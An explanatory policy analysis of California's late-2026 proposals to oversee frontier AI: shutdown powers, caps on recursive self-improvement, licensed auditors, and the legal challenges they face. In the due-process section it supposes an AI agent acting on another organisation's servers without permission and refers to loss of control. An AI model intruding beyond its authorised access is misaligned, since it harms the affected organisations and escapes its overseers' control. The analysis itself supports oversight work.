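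The Legislature could make a law effective as soon as Becerra signs it by passing it as an urgency statute, which takes two-thirds of each house. But an urgency statute can't create an office or change the duties of one, so a company might challenge a shutdown power passed this way. The proposed surcharge on audit fees, which would fund CalCompute, may also need two-thirds. Under Proposition 26 of 2010, most state charges count as taxes unless they cover the cost of serving or regulating the payer, and CalCompute would neither serve nor regulate most AI companies.

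AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, urged Newsom to act before he left office, either by calling a special session or by using existing authorities. A special session avoids the 31-day wait, and its laws take effect on the 91st day after it adjourns. If one had adjourned on 31 December, its laws would have taken effect on 1 April 2027, nine months earlier than ordinary ones.

The best argument for a special session was speed, but legislators would have had only four weeks between their return and the end of Newsom's term to write a shutdown power that no engineer or company had publicly reviewed. AVERI's other suggestion was more sensible. GovOps could publish strict IVO criteria early without anyone's permission, and a later law could then require companies to use the IVOs that qualify.

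### The bills of 7 December

Legislators introduced their bills in the regular session. Senator Josh Becker's office had announced his, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, three days earlier in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described the bill's limits on self-improving AI as "speed limits". Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

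Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, introduced two more bills, according to Focal News. One would temporarily pause the development of RSI, and the other would require continuous oversight of AI development by the outside evaluators that an earlier law established. If those evaluators are SB 813's IVOs, the second bill would make compulsory the voluntary scheme that Newsom had signed into law three months earlier. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the day's package also covered safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

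The Assure Act, which would put auditors inside major AI companies, overlaps heavily with McNerney's oversight bill, and the two may be the same bill. In an emergency, the act would also let state officials stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. Stopping a training run harms customers much less than withdrawing a model they rely on, so this may be the easiest shutdown power to defend.

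The bills don't match the recommendations exactly. GovOps proposed only an authority to cap RSI, while McNerney's pause would presumably apply even if no official had found a danger. The Legislature could combine his approach with Becker's by pausing RSI work while Cal OES gathers figures and sets the first limit. None of the provisions reported so far would extend whistleblower protection or shorten the deadline for incident reports, even though incident reporting is half of Becerra's pledge.

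No one has publicly estimated what any of this would cost. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out. Legislators will need at least a rough figure to judge complaints about the burden, particularly if the bills cover companies smaller than the five laboratories Becker has in mind.

### Supporters

The governor's office collected most of the published reactions, so it is not surprising that they are favourable. They are more useful for the reasons they give than as a measure of opinion.

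Alondra Nelson, one of the four advisers, said large technology companies had shown "a cavalier attitude toward risk". Rob Reich complained that there is "more oversight of the cafeteria" at a frontier developer than of its models. That is broadly true of outside inspection, but kitchen inspectors have an agreed list of things to check, and California has yet to write one for AI. Reich also argued that governing the technology would build public trust and so support innovation. GovOps secretary Nick Maduros argued much the same, calling safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin".

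Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said the report took the challenge seriously and urged Newsom and the Legislature to act immediately. His group then sponsored Becker's bill. Leonie Kessler, one of the group's policy directors, called the bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country and warned that failing to control self-improving AI could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

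Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI was more specific in his praise, saying the report contained detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authorities. If so, GovOps may have given legislators more help with triggers and procedures than its public summaries suggest. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigned for SB 813, valued the report as a practical plan for independent oversight and said "the time for navel-gazing is over". His organisation has spent years promoting this model, so his enthusiasm is little evidence that it will work.

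Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thought Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if he got the recommendations into law. Given the timing, that task may fall to Becerra instead.

### Companies and opponents

Anthropic welcomed the report cautiously. Its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led California's 2025 expert report, said the company was encouraged to see the new one advance the conversation on subjects such as independent evaluation. He stopped short of supporting a bill. Independent evaluation was also probably the part of the plan that would change Anthropic's own practice least, because the company had already published detailed terms for outside evaluators.

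OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have responded publicly to the recommendations. OpenAI's leaders asked California to strengthen SB 53 before the review, but Bonta has since sued the company. All three companies have signed the federal government's voluntary accord, which is a better guide to what they are now willing to accept.

Opposition to regulation in general is easier to find than opposition to the report itself. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press story from October, described founders and investors in San Francisco as delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. The trade group BSA had already objected to a separate California auditing regime.

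There was little direct criticism in November, probably because of the timing. Lobbyists have little reason to attack a list of recommendations when the wording of a bill is what will matter. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the Legislature weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. Compulsory audits are an obvious target for lobbying again in 2027.

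### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. If Congress did this for frontier AI, California's new law could become void on the day the federal one took effect.

GovTech reported in 2025 that President Trump's main spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

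Trump then tried an executive order, which he signed on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, asked the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order can put pressure on California, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the signing, and Bonta was still monitoring compliance with it in December 2026.

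A company could still argue that a California law conflicts with federal action already under way. The argument would be strongest against an emergency shutdown. If the armed forces relied on a model and California ordered its developer to turn it off everywhere, the state would be interfering with federal work, and a judge might well block the order. A bill could avoid most of this problem by exempting systems that serve only federal agencies. Ordinary audits and incident reports are much less likely to create a conflict, because a company can comply with them and still meet any federal request.

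California argues against broad pre-emption on the grounds that there is little federal law to replace the state laws it would lose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, warned that Congress might block state laws before building a federal regime. Congress can block state laws with one clause, but a working federal regime takes years to build, so blocking them first could leave a period with neither.

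Companies reasonably object to complying with fifty different state laws. That objection is weaker for now because the three existing state frontier laws, which the American Enterprise Institute compared, all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. If California adopted the November recommendations to require licensed verifiers and cap RSI, and New York and Illinois did not, the laws would differ in ways that are expensive for companies. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum, but Bonta said he was not counting on it.

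### Interstate commerce

Even where Congress has passed no law on the subject, courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens interstate trade too heavily. The proposals are unlikely to be discriminatory, because they would apply to large developers wherever they are based, and the heaviest costs would fall on California companies.

A challenge based on the burden is more plausible. About one in nine Americans lives in California. If people use a model at similar rates across the country, roughly eight-ninths of the Americans who lose it in a nationwide shutdown will live in other states. Those people will have had no vote on the officials who ordered the shutdown.

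The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) helps California. The justices upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from outside the state. Challengers generally have to show that a law's burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, and some of the justices doubted that judges could weigh such different things. Preventing a catastrophe is also a greater benefit than giving pigs more space. The state would have a stronger case if it could show that it had used the narrowest shutdown that would work.

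### Models run outside California

California's companies train and run models in data centres across the country, and some of their competitors have no office in the state. The *Ross* decision also helps California regulate this activity, because the justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid if it controls what businesses do elsewhere. But the state still needs some connection to the company and a way to enforce its order.

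The easiest case is a San Francisco company running a model in Texas. California can order the company's managers to use their own controls, so the location of the chips makes little difference.

SpaceX is harder for California to regulate because its headquarters are in Texas. California could make verification a condition of selling an AI model to Californians, much as it set conditions on pork sold in the state. A company could not avoid such a rule by moving its headquarters out of the state. SpaceX could much more easily challenge an order to stop a training run in another state for a model it had not yet sold to anyone.

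California can do very little about a foreign laboratory that has no business in the state and releases its models for anyone to download. It could penalise Californian companies that use a dangerous model, but that would be a different law from the one GovOps recommended.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the state was forcing companies to express opinions on controversial questions.

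AI companies could make the same argument about safety reports. It would be weak against a requirement to state how many chips a company uses for automated research, because courts more readily uphold laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. It would be stronger against a requirement to publish an opinion on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. The Legislature can reduce the legal risk by asking for test results, dates and quantities, and by letting companies file sensitive judgements confidentially.

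Shutdown orders and limits on research also raise the question of whether running or developing a model is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The law is unsettled, and the older cases did not involve anything like frontier models.

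California has a good answer to a free-speech challenge if it acts on what a system does. Breaking into a company's servers isn't protected speech, whether a person or an agent does it. But an order to withdraw a model because of the opinions it expresses would almost certainly fail, and it should. The bill should base the shutdown power on physical danger, intrusion or loss of control, and explicitly rule out a model's views as grounds for using it.

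### Due process

The government normally has to give a company notice and a hearing before taking away something valuable. Under an emergency order, the shutdown would come first and the hearing afterwards.

Courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The law gave inspectors a reasonably specific standard and mining companies a quick review. An AI shutdown law with both features would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A law that let officials act against any model they "deem dangerous" should be struck down because it would lack a specific standard.

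Writing the standard will be difficult. The Bureau of AI noted that California and Congress had produced several emergency proposals within a week, all of which assumed that someone could recognise an imminent catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. If engineers can't agree on when a company has breached the standard, the company can fairly complain that it could not have known.

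The shutdown power can avoid some of this problem by relying on observable events, such as an agent being active on another organisation's servers without permission. The problem is greater for a cap on RSI, because the state would have to define RSI before it could punish anyone for exceeding the limit. Becker's bill would require certain findings before Cal OES could intervene, which should help if the bill specifies them.

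### The federal alternative

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. In late September, technology executives joined Trump in Washington to sign a safety pact that he called "almost a constitution". The pact had no deadlines until December, when the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force.

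*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Each company is also to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by then. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

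| | Federal pledges | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company or the state, from a licensed list |
| Who sets the standards | The company | The state |
| Whether a company can refuse | Yes | No, once a law takes effect |
| When it starts | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Probably 2028 |
| When the audit has to finish | No date | For the Legislature to decide |

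The federal plan is much faster. The companies will have auditors before Becerra takes office and before a California committee can hear a bill. The plan also applies wherever the companies operate, which avoids disputes over interstate commerce, and it covers SpaceX as easily as OpenAI.

The promise requires very little, however. A company could keep it in full by signing a contract with a friendly auditor on 31 December and telling the auditor to start in the summer. It could also write undemanding internal standards and pass an audit against them. Licensing, state standards and state assignment of auditors are meant to solve these problems.

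The pledges aren't law, so they don't pre-empt anything, but they could affect the debate in Sacramento. Companies can tell legislators that they already have auditors and don't need a second set. The best response is to ask for the contracts. A committee could use them in January to check whether each auditor sees unreleased models, chooses what to examine and is allowed to publish criticism. If so, California could accept the same auditors as IVOs, provided they meet GovOps's criteria, and spare the companies some duplication.

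The pledges may also be partly enforceable under existing law. Once a company has told the public that an outside auditor checks its models, a false statement about the audit could count as deception under California's consumer law, and Bonta could sue over it.
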